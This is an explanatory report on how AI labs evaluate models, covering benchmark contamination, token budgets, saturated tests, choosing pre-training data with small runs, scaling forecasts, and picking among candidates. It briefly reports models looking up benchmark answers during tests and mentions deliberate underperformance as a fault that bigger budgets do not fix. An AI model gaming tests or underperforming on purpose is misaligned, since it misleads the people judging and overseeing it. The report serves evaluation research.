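Suppose model A can solve 70% of a test and model B 65%, and both have memorised the answers to the same fifth of it. They score 76% and 72%, so both scores are too high, but A still leads. If only B has memorised those answers, B scores 72% and A scores 70%. Memorisation inflates the estimate of what a model can do in both cases, but it leads to the wrong choice between the models only when the weaker one has memorised enough more of the test to outscore the stronger one.

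Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, measured how often contamination changes the ranking of models. They compared 47 public models' answers to questions from four benchmarks, in the original wording and in paraphrase. A model that has memorised a question should do better on the original wording. The two versions ranked the models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. Only 3 of 188 combinations of model and benchmark showed a model with a distinctly larger advantage on the original questions than its peers, over both paraphrases and newly written questions.

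The method could have detected a larger effect. When the researchers added a model deliberately trained on the test questions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it dropped 17 places in the ranking after they paraphrased the questions. In a simulation, the ranking changed noticeably only when contamination gave some models an advantage of about 16 points, and 95% of the observed advantages were 3.5 points or less.

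But the answers date from 2024 and come from models of the Llama 3 generation and earlier, none working as agents. The models also differed widely in ability, so their overall ranking would stay stable even if contamination reversed a few close pairs. Xiao and Cheng warn that their method misses some contamination in models trained to reason.

The evidence from late 2026 is less reassuring. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested four public base models, which have only been through pre-training. They gave each model a few solved examples and a question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, including a typo in one of them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%.

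The researchers then marked every reproduced question as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, which moved it from first to last, while DeepSeek lost only 1.5 points. This shows that the four models differed greatly in their exposure to the questions, but not that ERNIE is the weakest, because a model may be able to solve a question even if it has seen the answer, as with Opus 4.8. ERNIE would have kept first place if it could have earned a little over 60% of the lost points without having seen the questions. Judging by the published figures, it solved about 92% of the GSM8K problems it had reproduced and 86% of the others. Either it has considerable ability or it had memorised more than the probe detected, and only a test on new questions could show which is true.

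Qin and colleagues also found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, while working normally, stated apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with one for its predecessor, Kimi K3. A music task asks for a four-part harmony without giving vocal ranges. When the researchers asked K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges that the hidden tests check. A lab that compared the two versions on these tasks could mistake part of the difference in exposure to the hidden rules for progress.

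Looking up answers during a test can also reverse the ranking of two models. On another of Cursor's benchmarks, SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 led Opus 4.6 by 79.2% to 76.3% under the usual conditions, but trailed it by 71.6% to 76.1% when the models couldn't access the answers.

Together, the studies support using a public benchmark to compare models that are far apart in performance, but give much less support to using it for models that are close or that have different training data. Most candidates within one lab share their pre-training data, so much of the score inflation should cancel out when the lab compares them. It won't if the lab is testing a new dataset that contains the benchmark.

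One common check is to change the details of the tasks and see how far scores fall. Qin and colleagues found that on 89 coding tasks with small changes, Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's from 75.8% to 62.5%, which left their order the same. Part of such a drop may occur because the new versions are harder. Xiao and Cheng found that paraphrasing one benchmark lowered scores by about 21 points even for clean models, meaning those not trained on the benchmark, so the lab needs a clean model for comparison.

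A lab has to read transcripts to detect whether a model looked up the answers during a test. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* describes using an AI judge to read every passing attempt on Terminal-Bench. The agent may read a library's documentation and then write its own solution, but the attempt scores zero if the agent fetched the answer. A search that finds nothing isn't penalized.

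### Too little effort to draw out an ability

A test can also score a model well below its ability. The model may run out of tokens, get only one attempt, or work in a harness that doesn't suit it. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured this effect for the UK AI Security Institute in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They gave models much larger token budgets than usual and let them replace old parts of a long transcript with summaries and submit many answers.

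The gain from a larger budget depended heavily on the benchmark.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
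| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. The gains on the two coding benchmarks were small partly because the budgets were already large.

Letting a model submit more than one answer raised its scores on all five benchmarks, by 6.4 to 17.3 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 9.3 when it wasn't. Whether to count such gains depends on the decision. Someone trying to break into a computer finds out at once whether an attempt has worked, so a test of hacking ability should allow repeated attempts with feedback. A patient who asks a medical question gets no such feedback, so the model's first answer is a better guide to how the product will perform.

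The sign of a budget that is too small is a score still rising when the budget runs out. McFadyen and colleagues measure this as

growth at the limit = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2,

which gives points per tenfold increase in tokens. They treat anything below one point as levelling off. If a model scores 60% with 5 million tokens and 61% with 10 million, the growth is 3.3 points, and the test has not yet found the model's limit. On a set of 71 hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

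A lab that gives each new model the same modest budget as the previous one will also underestimate how much the new model has improved. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early as the budget grew, while later ones generally kept improving.

A score that has levelled off with one harness may still rise with a better one. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), AI models built harnesses for GPT-5.4-mini, a small model that averaged 48.8% on four benchmarks without one. With the best of these harnesses, it beat the much larger GPT-5.4, which had no harness, on all four. The gains were greatest where the builder could turn its reasoning into fixed steps for the small model to follow. A score achieved with a harness matters for a danger test if an attacker could build a similar one, but it supports a product claim only if the lab ships the harness.

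A larger budget doesn't fix refusals or deliberate underperformance. Artificial Analysis reports the share of attempts that refusals blocked, which sets an upper limit on the points lost to them. If refusals block 2% of attempts, they can have lowered the model's score by at most 2 points.

Readers of published scores can rarely judge how hard a lab tried to elicit the model's best performance. In a sample of 38 system cards, benchmark papers and outside evaluations, Angulo and colleagues found that 13% fully described the elicitation and none dealt with all five types of contamination. The two people who coded the documents often disagreed, so the percentages are rough.

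### Tests that have become too easy

Tests become less useful for comparing the top models as models improve. On 1 October 2026 the top three models on Terminal-Bench 2.1 scored 87.6%, 87.3% and 85.8%, according to Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026). The test has only 89 tasks, so those gaps are too small to rank the three. Vals AI has since archived the test and moved to version 4.0.

Besides checking whether scores bunch together near the top, a lab can look for individual tasks that no longer distinguish between models. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench count a task as saturated when every model of the latest generation, whatever its size or developer, solves it five times out of five. For version 4.0, they removed two saturated tasks and two more whose solutions had become public.

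Removing easy tasks makes scores look further apart without adding evidence. Suppose two models both solve 80 tasks out of 100 and both fail 10. Of the remaining 10, one model solves eight and the other model solves the other two, so the scores are 88% and 82%. Without the 80 easy tasks, they would be 40% and 10%. The gap grows from 6 points to 30, but it still comes from the same ten tasks, and two equally good models would split them at least that unevenly about 11% of the time. The lab needs new tasks that are hard enough to separate the models.

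One drawback of replacing tests is that scores from different versions can't form a single trend. Artificial Analysis's coding index went through eight versions between May and November 2026. When it replaced the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in June, OpenAI's Codex rose from 65 points to 76 with the same model, GPT-5.5, and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, The Decoder reported. To keep a trend going, a lab has to run its older models on the new test too.

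### The direction of the error

How much a fault matters depends on what the lab wants to conclude. For a product, the serious mistake is claiming an ability the model lacks, but in a test for a dangerous ability, such as hacking, it is missing one the model has. In the table, a false pass therefore means that a dangerous ability goes unnoticed.

| Fault | Score | Effect on a product claim | Effect on a danger test | When it distorts a comparison |
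|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests reject correct work | Too low | Understates the product | Risk of a false pass | One model is better at guessing or remembering what the tests want |
| Tests accept incomplete work | Too high | Overstates the product | Risk of a false alarm | One model more often leaves work incomplete |
| Contamination | Too high | Overstates the product | Risk of a false alarm | The models' exposure differs |
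| Weak elicitation | Too low | Understates the product | Risk of a false pass | One model needs more time, more tokens or another harness |
| Tasks too easy | Near the maximum | Hides differences between products | Can't show how far the ability extends | The models differ only on harder tasks |

In a test of dangerous abilities, contamination makes a model look more dangerous than it is, which leads to extra caution only if the lab acts on the high score. Staff who know that a hacking test is contaminated may be tempted to dismiss a high score, even though they can't tell without a fresh test how much of it reflects real ability. Contamination can also hide growth in a dangerous ability if it inflated the previous model's score more than the new one's.

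Weak elicitation is harmless when the test matches the product. If customers get one answer and a small budget, a test with the same limits measures what they will experience. The same score may greatly understate the danger from an attacker, who can spend more and try again. A lab that needs to judge both product quality and danger may have to run the same tasks twice, under different conditions.

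Faults can also offset one another, so correcting only one may make a score less accurate. On SWE-Bench Pro, looking up answers raised models' scores, while overly strict tests and missing requirements lowered them. Opus 4.8 scored 73.0% with the answers sealed off, which may understate its ability because about a quarter of the tasks could still fail a correct solution. If a lab used the benchmark to rule out a dangerous level of coding ability, sealing off the answers without repairing the tasks would make the lab less likely to flag a safe model but more likely to clear a dangerous one.

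## Choosing training data and forecasting large runs from small ones

When a lab chooses pre-training data, it has to compare large models that it hasn't trained yet and, for most of the options, never will. It can use small runs instead only if the best option at small size is also the best at full size, and if benchmark scores can distinguish the options in models too weak to answer many of the questions.

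### Ranking data recipes with small models

A data recipe specifies which sources go into the training data, in what proportions, how strictly to filter out low-quality text and how much repeated text to remove. To choose between recipes, a lab trains one small model on each, keeping everything else the same, then tests the models on a set of benchmarks and uses the recipe that scores best in the large run.

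The number of arithmetic operations in a training run is roughly

*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on. If *D* grows in proportion to *N*, the cost grows with the square of the model's size. A model with 150 million parameters then costs about 2% as much as one with 1 billion. A lab can compare 25 recipes at the smaller size for a little over half the price of one run at the larger size.

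Decision accuracy measures how often this procedure gets a comparison right. It is the share of pairs of recipes that the small models put in the same order as large models trained on the same recipes:

decision accuracy = (1/|*P*|) Σ 1[sign(*ŷ*_A − *ŷ*_B) = sign(*y*_A − *y*_B)].

*P* is the set of all pairs, *ŷ* is a small model's score and *y* is the large model's score. The bracket equals 1 when both differences have the same sign and 0 otherwise. Suppose a lab tries four recipes.

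| Recipe | Small model's score | Large model's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 41% | 62% |
| B | 38% | 60% |
| C | 39% | 57% |
| D | 35% | 55% |

Four recipes make six pairs. The small models rank B and C in the wrong order and the other five pairs correctly, so decision accuracy is 5/6, or 83%, compared with an average of 50% for guessing. Reversing B and C does no harm because the lab still chooses A. If the small models had reversed A and B instead, decision accuracy would still be 83%, but the lab would have chosen B and lost 2 points.

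A lab can't calculate decision accuracy for a choice it is about to make, because that would require training a large model on every recipe. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) measured it for research. The study trained models on 25 recipes at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds for each combination to vary the starting weights and the order of the data. Average scores on ten multiple-choice benchmarks put about 80% of recipe pairs in the same order at 150 million parameters as at 1 billion.

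The 25 recipes make 300 pairs, so about 60 were in the wrong order. Some of these were probably near ties, because the scores of the largest models had a standard deviation of up to 2 points between seeds for some recipes. The 80% figure also covers only a sevenfold increase in size. A lab that goes from 1 billion parameters to hundreds of billions is extrapolating much further than the experiment did.

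Predicting the order took far less compute on some benchmarks than on others. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, small models predicted it reliably with about a hundred-thousandth of the large models' compute. MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, also took little compute to predict. HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, needed much larger runs. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, only unfinished checkpoints of the largest models did better than chance.

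The small models solved almost no programming problems whatever their training data, so their scores on programming benchmarks at first couldn't help in choosing between datasets. When Magnusson and colleagues instead measured the probability that each model gave to the correct answer, decision accuracy on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of programming problems, rose from near chance to about 80%. On two mathematics benchmarks, it stayed near chance. As the small models approached the size of the large ones, the ordinary score became a better guide than the probability.

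### What makes a benchmark useful at small scale

A lab would like to know beforehand which benchmarks to trust. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, propose a check that needs no large models. It compares how far apart the recipes' scores are with how much each score moves at random. For a group of models with similar training costs,

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / average score.

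For the last few checkpoints of one training run,

noise = standard deviation of the scores / average score.

The signal-to-noise ratio is the signal divided by the noise. Suppose models trained with different recipes score between 30% and 36%, with an average of 33%, and the last checkpoints of a typical run vary around 33% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The signal is 6/33, or about 0.18, and the noise is 0.5/33, or about 0.015. The ratio is 12.

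Comparing scores across a run's last checkpoints requires no extra training, while repeating the run with a new seed takes as much compute as the first run. Heineman and colleagues found that checkpoints are a good substitute for repeated runs. They trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters, varying the starting weights in half of them and the order of the data in the other half. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between seeds also varied more between the last checkpoints (R² of 0.82 and 0.86, where 1 is a perfect fit).

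The signal-to-noise ratio accounted for about 63% of the variation in decision accuracy between benchmarks (R² = 0.626) in tests that used models with 60 to 750 million parameters to predict the ranking at 1 billion. Neither signal nor noise alone correlated with decision accuracy. A benchmark with a high ratio can still mislead, because the ratio measures how clearly the small models differ, and their order may change as the models grow.

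The researchers tested three ways to improve a benchmark. One was to keep only the parts with the best ratios. Using 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects instead of all of them raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points, and using six topics from AutoBencher, a set of machine-written questions, raised it by 5 points. Faulty questions seem to cause some of the noise. Of the 20 MMLU subjects with errors in at least 5% of their questions, ten were among the 20 subjects with the lowest ratios. But a lab that drops a subject won't notice if a recipe damages the model's knowledge of it.

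Another remedy was to average the scores of the last few checkpoints instead of using only the final one. In a test that used 60-million-parameter models to predict how 1-billion-parameter models would rank by average score on 30 benchmarks, averaging the small models' checkpoint scores raised decision accuracy from 68.9% to 70.7%. Averaging the large models' scores as well raised it to 71.3%, but a lab can't do that while it is still choosing.

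The biggest gains came from replacing the usual score with

bits per byte = −log₂ P(correct answer) / length of the answer in bytes.

A lower value means that the model assigns the correct answer a higher probability. The measure is informative even for a model that never produces a correct answer. The table shows decision accuracy when models with 150 million parameters were used to predict the order at 1 billion parameters.

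| Benchmark | Usual score | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 74.3% | 95.7% |
| MBPP (programming) | 68.3% | 95.3% |
| Minerva MATH (competition mathematics) | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 73.3% | 72.7% |
| Average score over 30 benchmarks | 77.0% | 83.7% |

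Part of this gain may come from an easier target. Heineman and colleagues' formula applies the same measure to the small and the large models, so the right-hand column shows how well small models predict the large models' bits per byte. The recipe that leads a model to assign the highest probability to correct solutions isn't necessarily the one that lets it solve the most problems. When Magnusson and colleagues kept the usual score for the large models, prediction accuracy for mathematics stayed near chance, and it passed 80% only when they judged the large models by probability too.

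### When identical settings favour the wrong recipe

Labs usually train all the small models with the same hyperparameters. These are the settings of the training process, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. Identical settings look fair, but once the lab has picked a recipe, its engineers tune the settings of the large run to suit that recipe. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, argue that a lab should therefore look for the recipe that does best with its own best settings:

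best recipe = argmin over *i* of [min over *λ* of loss(*i*, *λ*)],

where *i* is the recipe and *λ* the settings. The loss measures how badly the model predicts a fixed validation text that it did not train on.

A small change in training settings can reverse the ranking of two datasets. Wang and colleagues trained models with 125 million parameters on DCLM, a public collection of web text, and on a version of it with stricter removal of repeated text. At one typical learning rate, DCLM gave a lower loss and a better average score on five benchmarks. At a slightly higher rate, the stricter version did better on both measures.

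A simplified calculation for a single update shows how this can happen. With learning rate *η*, the update changes the validation loss by about

Δ = −*aη* + *bη*².

Here *a* measures how closely the update's direction matches the direction that lowers the validation loss, and *b* depends on how sharply the loss curves in the update's direction. Suppose recipe A has *a* = 1 and *b* = 4, and recipe B has *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 2. With *η* = 0.01, A lowers the loss by 0.0096 and B by 0.0088, so A looks better. With *η* = 0.1, A lowers it by 0.06 and B by 0.07, so B looks better.

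Tuning the settings separately for every recipe would solve the problem but require many more runs. Wang and colleagues instead suggest training every small model at a very low learning rate, between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶ (3 × 10⁻⁴ is common for models of this size). The term with *η*² then almost disappears. The small models learn little at this rate, but the lab only needs to know how they rank.

To test this, the researchers built 23 recipes. Ten were mixtures of text from The Pile, a public collection. Three were existing web collections, six had different levels of quality filtering, and four had different rules for removing repetition. The researchers tuned the large models, which had up to 1 billion parameters, separately for each recipe. The small and large models together took more than 20,000 runs. When the small models were trained at the usual learning rates, the rank correlation between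 their ordering of the recipes and that of the tuned large models was below 0.75. At lower rates, it was above 0.92 for all three types of small model. With the usual rates, a lab that took only its top few recipes to full scale could end up with a loss more than 0.25 above the best recipe's.

The result also limits what *DataDecide*'s 80% figure can support. Magnusson and colleagues set the hyperparameters by the same rules for every recipe, in both the small and the large models. Their experiment shows how well small models predict large models not tuned to the data, and the figure could be different for tuned models.

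A weakness of the low learning rate is that the ranking then mostly reflects how closely the training text resembles the validation text, so the lab has to choose validation text that represents what it wants from the model. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, show that this choice can reverse a comparison between datasets. They trained models on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama, and plotted scores on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, against validation loss. RedPajama looked better when they measured the loss on C4's text, and C4 looked better when they measured it on program code. However, Wang and colleagues found that low learning rates also improved predictions of most benchmark scores, so their result doesn't rest on loss alone.

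Small models are especially sensitive to their settings. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models with many random combinations of settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Thorough tuning is practical at the smallest sizes, since one run with 1 billion parameters takes as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million. The researchers recommend this approach for choosing a model's design but consider it much less useful for choosing data, because two models with the same loss can be expected to have similar abilities only if they trained on the same data.

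### How the Olmo 3 team built and used its test suite

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation, chose the data for its Olmo 3 family of open models, which have 7 and 32 billion parameters. The team built a suite of 43 tasks, more than four times as many as for the previous generation, and used different parts of it at different stages.

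| Part of the suite | When the team used it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Easy set | Small runs, with up to about 1 billion parameters | Bits per byte on known correct answers |
| Main set | Later stages and the large runs | Usual scores, such as the share of correct answers |
| Held-out set | After the release | Usual scores on MMLU Pro, DeepMind Math, LBPP (programming) and BBH (reasoning) |

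The team first collected 23,000 scores from 70 outside models and grouped the benchmarks that ranked those models similarly. After some manual changes, they had six groups, including mathematics, code and multiple-choice science. A new dataset is usually meant to improve an ability, such as programming, so the team averaged the scores within each group instead of tracking single benchmarks.

The team then checked the model size at which each benchmark becomes informative, and calculated signal-to-noise ratios. It dropped BoolQ because models tended to switch between favouring "yes" and "no" from one checkpoint to the next. CruxEval, which tests whether a model can predict a program's inputs and outputs, measures something useful, but the team left it out of the code average because it was too noisy.

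To set the proportions of its data sources, the team trained many models with 30 million parameters, each on 3 billion tokens with a different mixture. It usually trained five models per source, so choosing the proportions of 24 web topics would take about 120. For each task in the easy set, it fitted a formula that predicts bits per byte from the mixture, and then searched for the mixture with the best predicted average. It also limited how often any source could repeat. On models with 1 billion parameters, the chosen web mixture improved bits per byte by an average of 0.056 compared with the sources' natural proportions. Results got worse on 13 of 54 tasks, none by more than 0.035.

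The search can only favour abilities that the suite measures. When the team shifted the suite's emphasis to question answering, mathematics or programming, the resulting mixtures favoured that ability. Larger trials showed the same trade-off between abilities. In midtraining, a later stage that uses a smaller amount of better data, one trial mixture contained extra mathematics, code and written reasoning but no question-answering data. It scored higher than the final mixture on the mathematics group (60.8 compared with 57.3) but lower on non-science multiple-choice questions (69.6 compared with 77.4).

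Testing each midtraining dataset at full length would have been slow, so the team continued training a partly trained model on 5 billion tokens of the new data and 5 billion of web text. For comparison, it usually trained another copy on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. It then ran full trials of promising datasets with 100 billion tokens, because a dataset that helps on its own may help less in combination with others. The team also did some post-training on models from these trials to check that the gains lasted.

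In one of these short runs, the test made useful data look worthless. The team trained a model on example conversations with special markers for each turn. It scored 0 on GSM8K, compared with 49.4% without the markers, because it had started to write the markers in its own answers and the scoring program could no longer read those answers. When the team replaced the markers with ordinary text, the score was 46.0%.

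A dataset can also look better than it is because it contains the benchmark. The team searched its midtraining data for benchmark text and found complete validation or test sets, mostly in existing public datasets. It then compared a full trial on the original data with one on the cleaned data. Cleaning lowered scores on some benchmarks, including the reading test DROP, but not on others. The model did better on GSM8K with the cleaned data, even though the original data contained the whole benchmark, apparently because the leaked copies were formatted differently from the test.

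The held-out results only partly support the team's choices. On the mathematics benchmarks the team had used during development, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored 61.9 and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B scored 62.0. On DeepMind Math, a held-out benchmark that had not influenced the team's decisions, the model scored 29.6 to Llama's 40.3. Its training data included new problems modelled on the training questions of a development benchmark, so the development scores may overstate how well it compares with Llama. But the model beat its predecessor by 8.0 points on the development benchmarks and by 7.6 on DeepMind Math, so almost all of that improvement carried over to the held-out test.

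### Forecasting a task score in two steps

Ranking recipes doesn't tell a lab how good the large model will be, which it may want to know before it pays for the run. The usual forecast has two steps. The first fits a curve to the losses of small runs:

*L*(*C*) = *A* / *C*^*α* + *E*,

where *C* is compute and *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. The second step relates the loss to the score on a task:

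score(*L*) = *a* / (1 + e^(*k*(*L* − *L*₀))) + *b*.

This is an S-shaped curve. While the loss is high, the score stays near *b*, the score expected from guessing. As the loss falls, the score rises fastest around *L*₀ and then levels off at *a* + *b*.

Suppose the fitted values for the loss are *A* = 1.2, *α* = 0.15 and *E* = 1.8, and those for a test with four options per question are *a* = 0.75, *b* = 0.25, *k* = 8 and *L*₀ = 2.3.

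| Compute (smallest run = 1) | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 25% |
| 10 | 2.65 | 29% |
| 100 | 2.40 | 48% |
| 1,000 | 2.23 | 73% |
| 10,000 | 2.10 | 87% |

A lab that has trained only the two smallest models has scores of 25% and 29%, from which it can tell almost nothing about where the steep part of the curve begins. Once the curve is steep, small errors in the loss matter. For example, around a loss of 2.3, an error of 0.05 shifts the forecast by about 7.5 points.

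OpenAI forecast task performance from compute in its 2023 GPT-4 report. Meta did so in its 2024 Llama 3 report by first forecasting the loss on each task, then using that loss to forecast performance. Later studies have tested such forecasts on many more tasks, with less encouraging results. In 2025, Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores fell, moved up and down, showed no trend, were noisy, or jumped suddenly after a long flat stretch.

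Details of the test can also change the pattern. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, followed a clean curve in one set of experiments but rose and fell in another, which offered fewer answer options and differed in other ways. The 39% figure therefore describes one experimental set-up, and a lab has to check each of its own tasks before relying on a forecast.

Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of fitting curves to results from several sizes of small model to forecast how larger models would perform. None led to better choices of data than ranking the recipes at a single size with the same compute. A forecast can in principle predict that one recipe will overtake another as the models grow, but errors in the fitted curves may have cancelled out that benefit.

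Using bits per byte makes many, but not all, forecasts more accurate. Heineman and colleagues used models with up to 1 billion parameters to predict one with 13 billion. On Minerva MATH, the relative error fell from 11.9% with the usual score to 1.9% with bits per byte, but on the reading test SQuAD it rose from 7.6% to 27.8%. Tasks whose scores varied more between the large model's last checkpoints tended to have larger forecast errors. If a score moves by 2 points from one checkpoint to the next, a forecast within half a point of the result is partly due to luck.

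A more flexible method than fitting S-shaped curves may forecast task scores better. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that forecasts them from the losses on individual tokens, which an average loss conceals. Its mean error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, 44% less than with S-shaped curves. With an error of about 2 points, a lab can predict roughly what scores it will get for the money it spends, but it may not be able to choose between two recipes that differ by 1 point unless the errors for both go in the same direction.

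Even forecasts of the loss become unreliable for models much larger than those used to fit the curve. Lourie and colleagues (2026) found that small models follow the expected curve only with enough tuning. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they could not recover the curve. With 64 the curve was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Curves fitted to models with 4 to 34 million parameters predicted the loss well up to about ten times that size. Beyond that, curves fitted to separate samples of runs diverged, mainly because their estimates of *E* differed. As compute grows, the term *A* / *C*^*α* shrinks and the forecast approaches *E*, which is hard to estimate from small runs.

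In the worked example, a curve with *A* = 1.4, *α* = 0.125 and *E* = 1.6 matches the first three losses in the table to within 0.015, but at 1,000 units of compute it gives a forecast score of 78% instead of 73%.

The same uncertainty can change which option appears better. Lourie and colleagues compared two designs that differ in whether the network rescales the numbers passing through it before or after each main operation. Rescaling before gave better results at the sizes they tested. The curves predicted that rescaling after would do better at large enough sizes if each design had its own *E*, but not if both had the same *E*. They preferred rescaling before, partly because of the results they had and partly because it was easier to tune.

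### Correcting a large run while it trains

Once the large run has started, the lab tests checkpoints to see whether training is on course. It may pause a run for safety reasons, as OpenAI did in 2026, but most interventions deal with technical faults.

Training loss is available at every step, but it can mislead because each batch contains different text. *Open-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens. Between 150 billion and 250 billion tokens, the model's average training loss rose from 2.56 to 2.66, as if it were getting worse, while its loss on a fixed set of held-out text fell from 2.65 to 2.61. The team therefore used the training loss only to detect instability and judged progress by the held-out loss.

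Benchmark scores from the middle of a run are also hard to interpret because labs lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which improves the model. A checkpoint from the middle may therefore look worse than the progress so far would justify. For the smaller Olmo 3 model, the team could occasionally lower the learning rate to zero on a side branch and test the result. This would have taken too much compute for the 32-billion-parameter model, so the team instead averaged the weights of four checkpoints taken 1,000 steps apart and tested the averaged model.

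A lab that wants to stop the weaker of two runs early can average scores instead of weights. Heineman and colleagues found that at almost any point in training, a running average of each model's scores predicted which model would finish ahead better than the latest checkpoint's scores did. Averaging weights can also improve the finished model. The Olmo 3 team midtrained its larger model twice with different seeds and averaged the weights of the two resulting models. The merged model scored 2.9 points higher in mathematics than one of them and 1.6 points higher than the other, and the team kept it.

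Some problems show up first in the gradient, the set of weight changes computed from a batch. A sudden jump in its size usually comes from an unusual batch, and the lab can skip that batch. The Open-1B team's software skipped five updates whenever the gradient's size exceeded 5, about 40 times the typical value. This happened twice in 80,957 steps.

Skipping updates doesn't help when the cause is a lasting fault. In an earlier version of the run, the gradient began to grow slowly at about 116 billion tokens. The team traced this to a low-precision calculation that returned zeros for part of the gradient, and corrected it. Another version became unstable after about 2,000 steps. The team replaced one component at a time and found that the method for rounding weights to 8 bits was responsible. Fixing it added about 2% to the time per step, whereas training without the rounding would have added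 about 70%.

After a crash, the lab can restart from the latest checkpoint. The Open-1B run had seven segments because of engineering problems, and after each restart the team checked that the repeated steps gave exactly the same results. If a bug has affected training from the beginning, restarting from a checkpoint won't undo the damage, because every checkpoint is affected.

Such a bug may cause no sudden jump. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) mentions one in tensor parallelism, a way of splitting a model's calculations across several processors. According to the *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), the company's 3-billion-parameter model had trained on 1 trillion tokens and was doing worse than expected when the team traced the problem to this bug. Small runs that fit on one processor don't use that code, so they can't reveal the bug, but the lab can still use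 them to forecast the large run's results. If the large run falls short of the forecast by more than the forecast's usual error and the normal variation between checkpoints, the lab should check the code before blaming the data.

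## Choosing among trained candidates when the tests have become targets

According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a lab typically finishes post-training with several candidate models of similar overall quality, each better at different tasks. The lab scores them on a set of tests, then keeps the best one or combines several into one model. The more often a lab uses the same tests to choose, the less it can learn from their scores about the model it has chosen.

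### Why the winner's score is too high

Suppose a lab has ten equally good candidates, each with a true pass rate of 80%, and tests them on 500 tasks. The standard error of each score is 1.8 points, so some candidates land above 80% by luck and others below. When the lab picks the highest score, it also picks the luckiest candidate. If the errors are independent and roughly follow a normal distribution,

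expected overstatement = *e*(*N*) × SE,

where *e*(*N*) is the average value of the largest of *N* draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten candidates it is 1.54, so the best will appear about 2.8 points above their average.

Candidates usually take the same 500 tasks, so an easy or hard set raises or lowers all their scores together. If each pair of candidates disagrees on 10% of the tasks, only about 1 point of each candidate's standard error is independent of the others. The best of ten equally good candidates would then score about 1.5 points above their average by chance.

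| Equally good candidates | *e*(*N*) | Overstatement with independent errors (points) | Overstatement on the same tasks, 10% disagreement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.0 | 2.2 |

Real candidates differ in ability, so choosing the top scorer usually gains something. If *σ*(true) is the standard deviation of the candidates' true pass rates and *σ*(noise) is the part of the standard error that is each candidate's own,

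real share of the winner's lead = *σ*(true)² / (*σ*(true)² + *σ*(noise)²).

If true ability and test noise both have a standard deviation of 1 point across candidates, the top scorer of ten will, on average, score about 2.2 points above the mean but be only about 1.1 points better. Choosing that candidate is still sensible, but the lab should expect half of its lead to disappear on new tasks.

When a lab combines changes it chose by their test scores, the luck in those scores adds up. Suppose a lab tries 20 adjustments that make no difference, and compares each with the current model on the same tasks, with a standard error of 1.4 points for the difference. About ten will seem to help, by an average of 1.1 points. A lab that adopted all ten would expect a gain of 11 points and get no improvement. If it accepted only improvements that were significant at the 5% level, it would adopt one useless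 adjustment in every two such rounds, but it would also reject many small changes that do help. Either way, it should test the combined model on tasks that it didn't use to choose the adjustments.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

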